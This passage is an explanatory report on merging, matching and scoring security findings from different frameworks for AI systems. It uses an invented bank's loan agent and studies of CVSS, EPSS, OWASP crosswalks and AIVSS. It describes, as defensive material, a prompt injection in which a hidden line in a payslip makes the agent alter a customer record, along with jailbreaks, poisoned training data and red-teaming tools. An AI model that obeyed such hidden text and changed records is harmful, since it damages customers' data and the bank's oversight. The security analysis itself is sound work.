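Monthly snapshots also miss any late rise in a score before a listing, and the data end before EPSS versions 4 and 5. Still, a low EPSS score doesn't justify closing a finding when merging lists, and a missing score is not evidence of safety.

### Scores agree better when they answer the same question

The results from Hellsten and colleagues help explain the disagreement. The researchers reconstructed a simplified version of the grid operator's network from the December 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut off electricity to up to 225,000 customers for about three hours. They had to assume some details because the public report on the attack didn't disclose the real configuration. Their data cover 12 information systems and 27 software products, with 659 records of 592 different flaws.

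One study compared two versions of CVSS with EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a proprietary score from the US defence company Lockheed Martin. Three of the study's six authors work for Lockheed Martin, so it isn't an independent test of IronMiner.

For the 113 flaws that had complete scores in both CVSS versions, the study compares averages and spreads. It also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores give the same order, −1 when they give opposite orders, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. With $n$ items and no ties, the formula is

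$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two positions.

| Scores compared | What they estimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in CVSS 2 and CVSS 3 | Ease of attack, in both | 0.86 |
| Impact in CVSS 2 and CVSS 3 | Damage, in both | 0.82 |
| EPSS and IronMiner | Likelihood of exploitation, in both | 0.77 |
| EPSS or IronMiner, and CVSS | Likelihood against severity | Moderate |
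| SSVC and the others | Recommended action against a score | Weak |

The correlations use the year-long EPSS forecasts, which put the flaws in the same order as the 30-day ones.

Two scores agree strongly when they estimate the same thing, and less when they don't. An earlier and much larger comparison by Tan and colleagues, as summarised by Hellsten and colleagues, is consistent with this. It looked at roughly 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records, and found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. The 0.77 probably overstates how far EPSS and IronMiner confirm each other, because both draw on evidence such as public exploit code and reports of attacks.

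Two scoring systems can also rank flaws in the same order and still give very different numbers. Average exploitability was 8.26 under CVSS 2, where the maximum is 10, and 2.89 under CVSS 3, where the maximum is 3.9. Hellsten and colleagues read the gap as a sign of substantial differences in method, but much of it comes from the different scales. Someone who merged the raw numbers would wrongly conclude that flaws scored under CVSS 2 were much easier to exploit.

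The weak correlations for SSVC are simpler to explain, because 94% of the records have the same label, which leaves hardly any order to correlate. Of the 659 records, 621 were labeled Track, 27 Attend, 9 Track* and 2 Act. Track may well be the right label for all 621, but a team deciding which of them to fix first will need another source.

Merging can't remove disagreement between frameworks or scores that measure different things, and it shouldn't be used to try. At the invented bank, the merged finding for C (the library flaw) should list its CVSS score separately from the fact that outsiders can't easily reach the flaw. Koscinski and colleagues warn that simply averaging the scores may amplify the noise. Hellsten and colleagues propose formulas for combining them, but these are untested.

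This explanation should also apply to AI systems, because AI security frameworks are likewise designed to answer different questions. The size of the correlations doesn't carry over, since five of the bank's six findings lack most of these scores.

### What each framework leaves out

Correlations compare only the findings that two lists share. The bank's threat-based list puts A, B and C in that order, and its vulnerability-based list has C, A, B. The positions differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is

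$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(1+1+4)}{3(9-1)} = -0.5$$

The threat-based and control-based lists share only B and E, which are in the same order on both, so their correlation is a perfect 1. But each list lacks two findings that the other contains. The remaining four pairs of lists have no calculable correlation, because they share fewer than two findings or one list has only ties. Reporting only correlations would therefore miss most of what is wrong with the bank's lists.

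Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. A threat counted as covered if the score was 2 or 3.

| Framework | Threats covered |
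|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | 65.3% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's AI office | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| AI security framework of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |
| Responsible AI guidelines of the US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% |

Most of this coverage is indirect. OWASP's list had the most threats with a score of 3, but they made up only 14.5% of the total. The Defense Innovation Unit's low figure is unsurprising because its document is a set of ethical guidelines.

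OWASP's framework covers 65.3% of all the threats, or 126, so it must cover most of at least one category, contrary to the abstract's claim that no framework does. Its average of 2.16 for threats to agents' identity also contradicts the claim, because a framework that covered only half of a category could average no more than 2 there, with half the threats at 3 and half at 1. Nguyen and colleagues may have been thinking of another of their results, that no category averages as much as 1.6 across all 16 frameworks.

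The list of threats is a bigger problem. Generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidates, and one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review. The prompts asked for threats that differ from those facing a single AI model, which disadvantages older and more general frameworks. The percentages also depend on how finely the list divides each subject. It has 34 entries each for data leakage and unpredictable behaviour, but only 7 for injection, the category that includes the top entry on both OWASP lists.

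So the exact figures, and small differences between frameworks, deserve little weight. The differences by category are more useful. OWASP's list did best on agents' identity, memory and use of tools, ATLAS on the exploitation of trust between agents, and ENISA's framework on timing and monitoring. Together, the 16 frameworks cover 188 of the 193 threats, or 97%, compared with 65% for the best single framework.

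Merging can therefore repair gaps in coverage better than it can repair any other kind of disagreement, provided that somebody has checked the system against each framework. It can't help with threats that none of the frameworks include.

A framework may also cover a threat without giving it a clear category. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has come to trust it. According to *MCP-38*, this falls into several categories of OWASP's agentic list but matches none exactly. Two assessors could file the same rug pull under different categories, making it look like two findings with different ranks.

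### Assessors disagree with each other and with themselves

Two people who score the same flaw with the same system often get different results. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS in their work. Each person used version 3.1 to rate four flaws from a set of eight, all of common types.

Participants split about 60 to 40 on Scope (whether an attack on one component affects others outside its control) for every flaw on which the researchers tested it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants were similarly divided on whether a user must do something for the attack to succeed. In one case, the attacker had planted code in a web page, where it would run whenever someone opened the page. Officially, opening the page counts as user interaction, but only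 58% of participants chose that answer.

These answers can change a score a lot. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without an account, and the flaw seriously damages data integrity but does no other harm. If an assessor decides that a user must act for the attack to work and that no other component is affected, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 6.5, which is medium. A second assessor could agree on every technical fact, answer both questions the opposite way, and get 8.6, near the top of the high range.

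Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) differed from the original. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the official answer in the main survey. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of the participants had never read it.

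The survey probably overstates how much scorers disagree in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately chose questions that experts had described as contentious, and participants worked alone, whereas colleagues often review each other's scores. CVSS 4.0 has also replaced the Scope metric with separate metrics for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

The results for missing safeguards are the most relevant to the bank. One of the eight cases was a website without a setting that makes a certain kind of attack harder. Its ratings varied more than any other case's, and 15 of the 27 people who rated it twice changed their minds. Some thought it wasn't a vulnerability and deserved a zero. The bank's missing logs (D) and missing override procedure (F) are also absent safeguards, so assessors who force them into CVSS will probably disagree at least as much.

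There is less evidence about how consistently people rate AI systems. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and only 19% did for severity of harm. The study was not about security, and three raters is very few. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used language models to score 56 attacks on language models and had people check the scores, so it can't show how far human assessors would agree.

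Merging lists from different frameworks doesn't fix inconsistent ratings, because each list brings its raters' errors with it. Having several people rate the same finding on the same scale can help. If one rater's reliability is $r$, and different raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Based on the mental-health study's 0.186 for severity, combining three raters' scores would raise reliability to about 0.41. Reaching 0.8 would take 18 raters, which few organisations could provide for every finding.

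Even 18 raters wouldn't be enough if their disagreements are systematic, as they were in that study, where the experts had different views of what an AI system should do at all. If one assessor at the bank thinks a loan officer must always be able to override the agent, and another thinks an appeal afterwards is enough, the average of their ratings for F represents neither view. The bank should decide which rule it wants and then rate F against it.

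For CVSS, it also helps to keep each assessor's answers to the scoring questions along with the final score. If two assessors score the same finding 6.5 and 8.6, whoever merges the findings can then see which answers differ and look up the official guidance on those questions.

### The OWASP vote against the incident record

The most direct measurement for AI involves all these causes at once. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the practitioners' vote behind the OWASP list with the incident record. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, call their analysis exploratory. Kappa was about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anything from slightly worse than chance to fairly good.

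The vote and the incidents measure different things, and the incident record is incomplete. About 95% of the incidents came from software vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to include a case where an agent misled a loan officer and nobody reported a flaw.

Classifying the incidents added more uncertainty. Three language models sorted them into categories, and when people checked samples, the labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores. A human reviewer also labeled 1,200 incidents blind, including some on which the models had disagreed, and differed from the models' consensus about three-quarters of the time. With only one reviewer, it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed. The vote was also small, with about 29 respondents.

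The analysis also explains that OWASP built the final list by putting estimated incident rates, rather than rank positions, on a common scale with the vote. For three entries, including data and model poisoning, Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many incidents the models had missed, so the vote alone determined where those entries ranked. If the bank uses the OWASP order to rank E (fine-tuning data of unknown origin), it is relying on those 29 or so opinions and no incident data.

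None of these studies had several teams check the same AI system and then compared their ranked lists, which is the comparison the bank would most like to see. The bank can get part of the answer with little effort by having two people on the same team rate the team's findings separately before merging, using the same framework and evidence. If they rate C very differently, the framework can't explain the difference, and the bank should settle the rating before comparing it with anyone else's.

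## How can findings from different frameworks be matched without losing any?

The invented bank's four lists have 14 entries but only six distinct findings, because B and E are on three lists each and the other four are on two each. The letters A to F make the duplicates easy to see. Real teams don't share labels, so one list might have "no audit trail for tool calls" and another "record-keeping duty not met", and somebody has to notice that both refer to the agent's missing logs.

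The bank matches findings in four steps. It puts every entry into a common form, picks out pairs that might be about the same weakness, decides how the entries in each pair relate, and then joins them, links them or leaves them alone. Joining merges several entries into one finding, while linking keeps two findings separate and records how one affects the other.

### A common form

The threat-based team describes an attack, the control-based team a missing safeguard and the legal team an unmet duty, so two entries about the same weakness may have hardly a word in common. A form with five parts makes them comparable. For the bank it looks like this:

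| | Component | Weakness | Attack it allows | Missing safeguard | Unmet duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's document reading | The model obeys text in applicants' files | A hidden line changes a record | A check on changes that a document triggers | None recorded |
| B | The record-changing tool | Its permissions are wider than the task needs | Any way of misleading the agent does more damage | Narrow permissions | None recorded |
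| C | The library that serves the model | A published flaw with a CVE ID | An attack from the internal network | A corrected version | None recorded |
| D | The agent's actions | Nobody can trace what the agent did | None directly | Logs | Logging |
| E | The fine-tuning data | Nobody knows where the examples came from | Planted examples | A record of origin | Data |
| F | The loan assessment process | Staff have no set way to overrule the agent | None | An override procedure | Human oversight |

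The component and the weakness matter most for matching. The component has to be specific, even for C, because a CVE ID identifies a flaw in a product, not a particular installation of it. If the bank ran the library on two servers, updating one would leave the flaw on the other.

The bank should write down whether "none recorded" means that a team checked and found nothing or that nobody checked. *Metadata mappings*, a design note from the industry group CoSAI, warns that blanks in its tables of AI risks mean either uncertainty or no clear match.

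Putting findings into a shared set of categories doesn't reliably show which ones match. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, offers a set with nine domains and 53 threats, and was able to place all 133 incidents from a public database in it. This shows that the categories are broad enough, but not that two people would put the same incident in the same place. Of the 133 incidents, 81 went into a single domain, Misuse, which includes prompt injection, deepfakes and staff using unapproved AI tools, so two findings in that domain may have nothing else in common.

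### Picking out candidate pairs

Pairing each entry with every entry in the bank's other lists gives 73 pairs, ten of which are true matches. One person could read all 73 in a morning. Four lists of 50 entries each would give 15,000 pairs, so a larger organisation needs a way to narrow them down.

Sorting by component rules out most pairs, and a shared identifier such as C's CVE ID picks out some obvious matches. Software can also compare the wording of findings. *Semantic Similarity-Based Clustering of Findings From Security Testing Tools* (2022) applied this to ordinary software, where several testing tools often report the same problem. The project published a set of hand-grouped findings and compared several automatic grouping methods.

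Wording is an unreliable guide to whether findings match. "No audit trail" and "record-keeping duty" match but share no words, while A and B are different findings that both mention the agent, changes and customer records. Similar wording is therefore only a reason to compare two findings. *SMSI* (2026), a project on ordinary systems, reaches much the same conclusion from earlier work on choosing safeguards, in which text similarity could support human choices but not replace them.

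According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), research on automated matching has mostly dealt with the narrower problem of linking CVE flaws to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. This might help with C, the bank's only finding with a CVE ID. Even for CVE flaws, *SMSI* treats each link as a hypothesis to check against the system's design and purpose.

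### Which relations justify joining two entries?

A table that merely pairs up entries from two frameworks leaves out how they relate. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for doing better. One part of it borrows five relations from set theory. NIST designed them for entries in documents, but they work for findings too:

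| Relation | First entry | Second entry | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The agent's actions leave no log | There is no audit trail for the agent | Join |
| Subset | The agent's record changes leave no log | The agent's actions leave no log | Keep the first as a separate part of the second |
| Superset | The agent's actions leave no log | The agent's record changes leave no log | Keep the second as a separate part of the first |
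| Intersects | The agent and the website leave no logs | The agent leaves no logs and has no override procedure | Split, then match the parts |
| No relationship | The agent's actions leave no log | The library has a published flaw | Leave apart |

Two entries can be merged only if their relationship is "equal". If the bank merged two entries when one was a subset of the other, a developer could add logs for record changes and close the merged finding, even though the agent would still read documents and draft assessments without being logged.

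Overlapping entries need splitting because "intersects" doesn't identify the shared part. In the table, the first entry splits into the agent's logs and the website's logs, and the second into the agent's logs and the override procedure. The two parts about the agent's logs are equal, so the bank can merge them and keep the other two as separate findings.

How two entries relate can depend on the basis for comparing them. Scarfone and colleagues allow comparison by wording, meaning, or the result of carrying the entries out. Their example is a pair of NIST entries on managing identities that are nearly identical, but one says "users" and the other says "individuals". The entries only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents. The bank should compare findings by meaning or result.

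Two findings match when both rest on the same fact about the same component, regardless of how their framework entries relate. The bank could have two agents that both obey hidden instructions, and the findings would fall under the same OWASP entry but need separate fixes. A law on logging could require more than a security framework does, so that the two rules only intersect, but a bank with no logs at all would break both for the same reason.

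### Matching the bank's findings

A and B fail this test. The evidence for A is that the model obeyed a line in a payslip, while the evidence for B is the tool's access settings. A filter for hidden text would leave the wide permissions in place, so the agent could still damage records by mistake. Narrowing the permissions would not stop the agent from obeying strangers' instructions within the permissions it still had.

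The bank should link them because B makes A worse. NIST's method also has relations for this, in which one item supports another as an example, an essential part or a prerequisite. They describe how safeguards help achieve a goal, but similar labels suit weaknesses. Which label fits A and B depends on which field the test changed. If the agent needs to edit that field for its work, the attack would succeed even with narrow permissions, and B only adds to the damage. If the agent doesn't need to edit it, that attack depends on B. The bank can check which case applies by looking at the altered record, which is on file.

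Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the strongest direct relations, because a mapping full of tenuous ones loses its value. Without that limit, D could be linked to everything, since missing logs make almost any attack harder to trace.

D is on two lists, with a priority of 1 on one and no rating on the other. Both entries come from the same test session, so the bank merges them and keeps both verdicts, but the second entry adds no evidence. The two teams may later disagree about whether the problem is solved. If the law requires the bank to keep logs for longer than the security team planned, the merged finding has to stay open until the legal team is satisfied too.

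E is harder because, although all three teams rely on the empty origin column, the threat-based team is worried about planted examples. All three entries can go into one finding, but to settle the threat-based team's concern, someone would have to inspect the examples that came from applicants as well as fill in the column.

### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 1, 2026) maps 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO. These mappings can serve as candidate matches for findings about AI systems.

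*GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by the project's founder, Guilherme Junior, describes an earlier edition with 41 entries: ten from the 2025 list for LLM applications, ten from the agentic list and 21 from an OWASP list of data-security risks. Each of its 67 files paired one list with one framework and gave the controls that address each weakness. One script converted the files into data that other programs can use, and another checked sections, links and counts.

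Such checks find broken links but not wrong controls, which the project relies on people to catch. OWASP says that contributed data goes through peer review as well as automated validation, and the GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* lists an inaccurate mapping, such as one that cites the wrong article of the EU AI Act, as a problem to report. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often the mappings are right.

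The bank could look up excessive agency, the OWASP entry for B, and find the controls that other frameworks recommend against it. If one of those controls is marked as missing on the control-based list, the bank has a pair of findings to examine. But it shouldn't join findings just because they lead to the same control. The crosswalk connects weaknesses to controls, and one control can help with many weaknesses. Logging, for example, is useful against most attacks, so a rule that joined all findings with logging among their controls could put A, B and D in one record.

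The crosswalk also contains no information about a particular system, so the bank can't use it to determine whether a control is in place, whether it works, or how serious a finding is. The earlier edition's web application let organisations tick the frameworks they had implemented and see which weaknesses were still uncovered. Organisations that only ticked frameworks were labelled "Self-Assessed". A bank could tick NIST's framework in good faith and still have a tool with far too many permissions. The "Tool-Validated" label required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so up to 21 could have none.

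Other publishers attach similar warnings. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists mappings submitted by users of its AI Risk Management Framework. It states that listing a mapping does not imply that NIST endorses it or that one document fully covers the other. CoSAI describes its mappings as approximate in places and not authoritative.

Anyone who copies a match from a crosswalk should also copy the editions it refers to. In the 2025 OWASP list, LLM06 means excessive agency. If the codes in the 2026 list follow its new order, LLM06 there means unbounded consumption, and a program that compares only codes would match B with a finding about running costs.

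### Tools that tag findings automatically

Some testing tools tag their findings with framework entries as they run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that attacks AI systems on an operator's instructions. Each finding includes the attacker's prompt, the system's response, a severity level, a link to the full conversation, and tags for OWASP, ATLAS, NIST and Google's Secure AI Framework.

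The software picks tags based on the type of attack and the category of its goal. The tags are therefore consistent, but they don't depend on what is wrong inside the system under test. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, the agent produced 573 findings, ranging from a phishing email to a job advertisement in gendered language. The published table of tags for the trial has only five entries, so very different findings shared the same tags.

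Tags like these are useful for collecting candidate matches and for showing an auditor which findings concern which framework, but they are too coarse to decide whether two findings are the same. At the bank, the tool might correctly tag A as prompt injection, but it would give the same tag to an attack in which a hidden line makes the agent reveal another customer's data. An attack tool wouldn't produce F at all.

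Dheekonda and colleagues let a person overrule the software, because automated judges sometimes misclassify a response or overrate its severity. They describe corrections to a finding's outcome and severity but not to its tags, so the bank would need its own check on the tags.

The web tool in *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) chooses OWASP and ATLAS entries even earlier, before any testing, based on the type of model. It produces a checklist of what to look for, so two banks with the same type of model would start with the same checklist.

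### How accurate is matching?

No study seems to have measured how accurately people or software match findings from different AI security frameworks. The closest measurement concerns safeguards and comes from *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026). In that study, a language model sorted 20 safeguards from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which groups safeguards by what they do, such as preventing a loss or supporting decisions.

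| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses only categories that exist | No violations of 82 rules |
| Agrees with a human expert | Kappa of 0.847 |
| Agrees with a route through published crosswalks | 7 of 11 safeguards |
| Tells apart pairs with nearly the same wording | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Gives the same answer after rewording | 79% |

The first two results look excellent. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 across three runs of the model and the expert, but half of the six pairings behind that number compare the model with itself. If the three runs agreed perfectly with each other and each reached 0.847 with the expert, the average would be about 0.92. The kappa of 0.847 between the model and the expert is therefore more informative, though it comes from one expert and 20 safeguards.

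The 3 out of 8 result matters more for merging findings. The model often confused safeguards that assess a threat with safeguards that resist it, because the descriptions of both use the same vocabulary. A search for candidate pairs deliberately collects entries that look alike, so the remaining decisions are mostly of this difficult kind. With only eight pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but a high score on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee a high score on close ones.

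The rewording result is also a problem because different teams word their findings differently. If a new phrasing changes the category in about one case in five, two descriptions of the same weakness can easily end up in different categories. The low agreement with published crosswalks is harder to interpret. Voicu attributes it to ambiguity in how different crosswalks treat the same safeguard. If so, model errors may not be the cause.

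Results on related tasks are mixed. *ReCon* (2026) had eight small language models judge whether a set of policies met 93 ISO security controls. The best had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) used larger models to adapt security controls to a system. The best model's decisions matched expert judgement 75% of the time, and another 15% of its controls needed only minor edits. Newer models may well do better, but the bank should test them on its own close pairs before relying on them.

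People aren't a perfect standard either, and the OWASP incident analysis relied on a single human reviewer. Voicu suggests measuring how closely people agree with each other and not expecting more than that from a model. At the bank, two people could match the same 20 or 30 pairs separately, then discuss any they disagree on. Scarfone and colleagues advise having other experts review a sample before the main work starts, to reduce individual bias. They also suggest going through the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes turns up relations the first pass missed.

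Simple rules can catch some of a language model's mistakes. In *AspisAI* (2026), a model proposes relations between standards, and a separate program accepts a proposal only if both entries exist, the relation type is permitted, and the proposal agrees with NIST's published references. The program flags everything else as a probable invention. This is a sensible way to keep out made-up entries, but it would also flag correct matches that NIST's references don't support, so a person should read the rejected proposals too.

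### False matches and missed matches

A false match joins two different weaknesses in one record, so when somebody fixes one and closes the record, the other disappears from view while attackers can still use it. A missed match leaves one weakness in two records, so two people may investigate it, or one manager may accept the problem while another pays to fix it. The duplicate also takes up a place near the top of the plan and gives the weakness extra weight if the bank later counts votes. These problems are annoying, but they tend to come to light when the second person finds the work already done.

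The bank can use the difference in cost to decide how sure it needs to be. Let $p$ be the probability that two entries are about the same weakness, $F$ the cost of a false match and $M$ the cost of a missed one. Joining has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a false match would cost the bank €40,000 because a weakness stays open, and a missed match would cost €2,000 in duplicated work. The bank should then merge two entries only if it is more than 95% sure they match. If the merged finding keeps each team's own test for closing it, somebody will probably notice a false match before the weakness is forgotten. If that cuts the cost of a false match to €3,000, the threshold falls to 60%. These amounts are invented, and few organisations could estimate them well, but they show why it helps to make merges easy to undo. When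 in doubt, the bank can link the entries instead, which keeps both visible.

False matches can also build up in chains. Software that groups similar entries may join A to B because both concern record changes, then B to D because both concern the tool's actions. A and D then end up in one record even though nobody would have paired them. Whoever approves a merged finding should therefore compare every entry in it with every other.

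### What a merged finding must keep

A merge is easy to undo if the original entries survive inside it. For D, the merged finding would contain these two:

| | Control-based entry | Regulatory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | No audit trail for tool calls | Record-keeping duty not met |
| Source | NIST Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft | EU AI Act, as in force on the review date |
| Assessor and date | Security team, with date | Legal team, with date |
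| Evidence | Test session with no log entries | The same session |
| Original rating | Priority 1 | Unmet duty, no rating |
| Place on the list | Second of four | Tied with E and F |
| Closed when | Staff can trace every tool call | The legal team confirms that the logs meet the duty |

The bank should keep both ratings. "Priority 1" and "unmet duty" can't be averaged, and the bank must meet the duty regardless of what the security team thinks of the risk.

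The merged finding also needs some fields of its own:

- an identifier, the component and a neutral description of the weakness
- the relation between the entries, the reason for joining them, and who decided and reviewed it
- links to other findings, with the type of link
- the reason why each of the other lists lacks the finding
- a history of earlier joins and splits.

The reason for joining findings should be recorded because a relation between them is a judgement. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines it as the comparison that a mapping's developer "asserts". A later reader who knows the reason can disagree with it. Recording why a finding is absent keeps one that a team never tested for, such as A, from being mistaken for one that the team checked and cleared.

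Two checks show whether anything has gone missing. First, if the bank deletes the merged findings, it should get its four original lists back with the same wording, ratings and order. Second, every original entry should be in exactly one merged finding. The bank's findings A to F contain 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2 entries, which add up to the 14 in the original lists.

Counting the entries can't reveal a false match. If someone joined A and B, the bank would have five merged findings that still contained 14 entries. To catch that mistake, a second person has to read the evidence for A and B and check whether both rest on the same fact.

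## Can every finding be given a score on one scale?

After matching, the invented bank has six findings, but their ratings take different forms. C has a CVSS score of 9.8, D has a priority of 1 and an unmet legal duty, and A has a successful test and the top entry on an OWASP list. If every finding had a number on one scale, the bank could sort them. Several formulas now exist for this, and with enough effort, an analyst can use them to score almost any finding. It is much harder to show that a higher score means a more urgent finding, and hardly anyone has tried.

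### Why software scores fit AI weaknesses poorly

CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which suits finding C, the library flaw. It is less suited to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safety rules, because the harm may lie entirely in what the model then writes, with no stolen data or interrupted service. Finding F (no procedure for a person to override the agent) could leave an applicant without a mortgage, and a CVSS score does not measure that harm.

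A faulty library usually behaves the same way every time, but a language model might follow a hidden instruction in three attempts out of ten. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, low and high, so it can't distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. The line hidden in the payslip changes a customer record only because the agent has a tool for changing records.

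In 2024, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* tested how well four existing schemes separate attacks on language models. It covered 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The schemes were CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD is an old Microsoft scheme that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, while the OWASP Risk Rating averages ratings for likelihood and impact. Three language models answered each scoring question, and the researchers averaged the answers and checked the reasoning.

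The scores varied little between attacks, particularly on questions with a fixed set of answers, like those in CVSS. More general questions separated the attacks better. Nearly identical scores are useless for ranking, but the problem may be smaller than the study suggests, because averaging three models' answers pulls the scores towards the middle.

The researchers also tried their method on nine published software flaws that already had official scores. The models matched every CVSS answer for seven of the nine, but every SSVC answer for only one. The CVSS answers had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The study gives good reason to be cautious about using software scores for AI, but its method was too weak to measure how badly they fit.

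### AIVSS: adding the agent's powers to CVSS

OWASP has since developed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. It released the latest version, 0.8, on March 19 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can take actions. In OWASP's example, a flaw lets an attacker send commands to a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

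An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't allow scores from version 3.1, so if C's 9.8 came from that version, the bank would have to score the flaw again. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
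- decisions that nobody can trace
- memory between sessions
- changing identities or roles
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself.

With $C$ for the CVSS score and $F$ for the sum of the ten factors, the formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP applies the formula to ten scenarios, all with $T$ at 0.97 and $M$ at 1:

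| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over an agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Leftover administrator access | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Impersonation with a deepfake | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| False data fed to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
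| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing or wrong logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Gradual manipulation of an agent's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

AIVSS mostly raises all the scores. In OWASP's own examples, only one pair of findings changes places, the spreading failures and the deepfake, though OWASP warns that AIVSS can reorder findings substantially. Before mitigation, the formula amounts to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, and in the missing-logs example the 10 gets 63% of the weight. With the same factors, a finding with a CVSS score of 0 would still get 6.3.

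Most of the ten factors describe the agent rather than the flaw, so an organisation with a single agent, like the bank, might well use nearly the same factor sum for all its findings. If the sum, $T$ and $M$ are the same for every finding, AIVSS ranks the findings in the same order as CVSS does.

OWASP advises users not to average scores across findings, and to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. This is sensible, but seven of the ten examples are critical and the other three are high, so users who follow the advice get only two groups of tied findings. OWASP is drafting a decision tree based on SSVC to accompany the scores, which might separate the tied findings better.

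OWASP's scoring method counts some facts twice. It tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they work out the CVSS score, and then to rate the tools again as one of the ten factors. In the missing-logs example, the lack of logs counts as damage to integrity in CVSS and also adds a full point for decisions that nobody can trace. The example adds another half point for memory between sessions because the gaps in the logs persist until someone fixes them, but that isn't what the factor is supposed to measure. Without those two entries, the score would still be high, at 7.6.

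Mitigations can also change the order a lot. Strong mitigations multiply a score by 0.67, which lowers a 10.0 to 6.7, below the 7.1 for gradual goal manipulation. OWASP calls this multiplier provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

The formula itself has already changed. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. With that version, they averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. One threat, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the user authorises a payment, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5:

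$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 = 7.2$$

The same inputs give 9.4 in version 0.8, though one of the ten factors has changed since. The example with missing logs would drop from 8.3 (high) to 5.7 (medium) under the old formula. An AIVSS score therefore means little without its version number.

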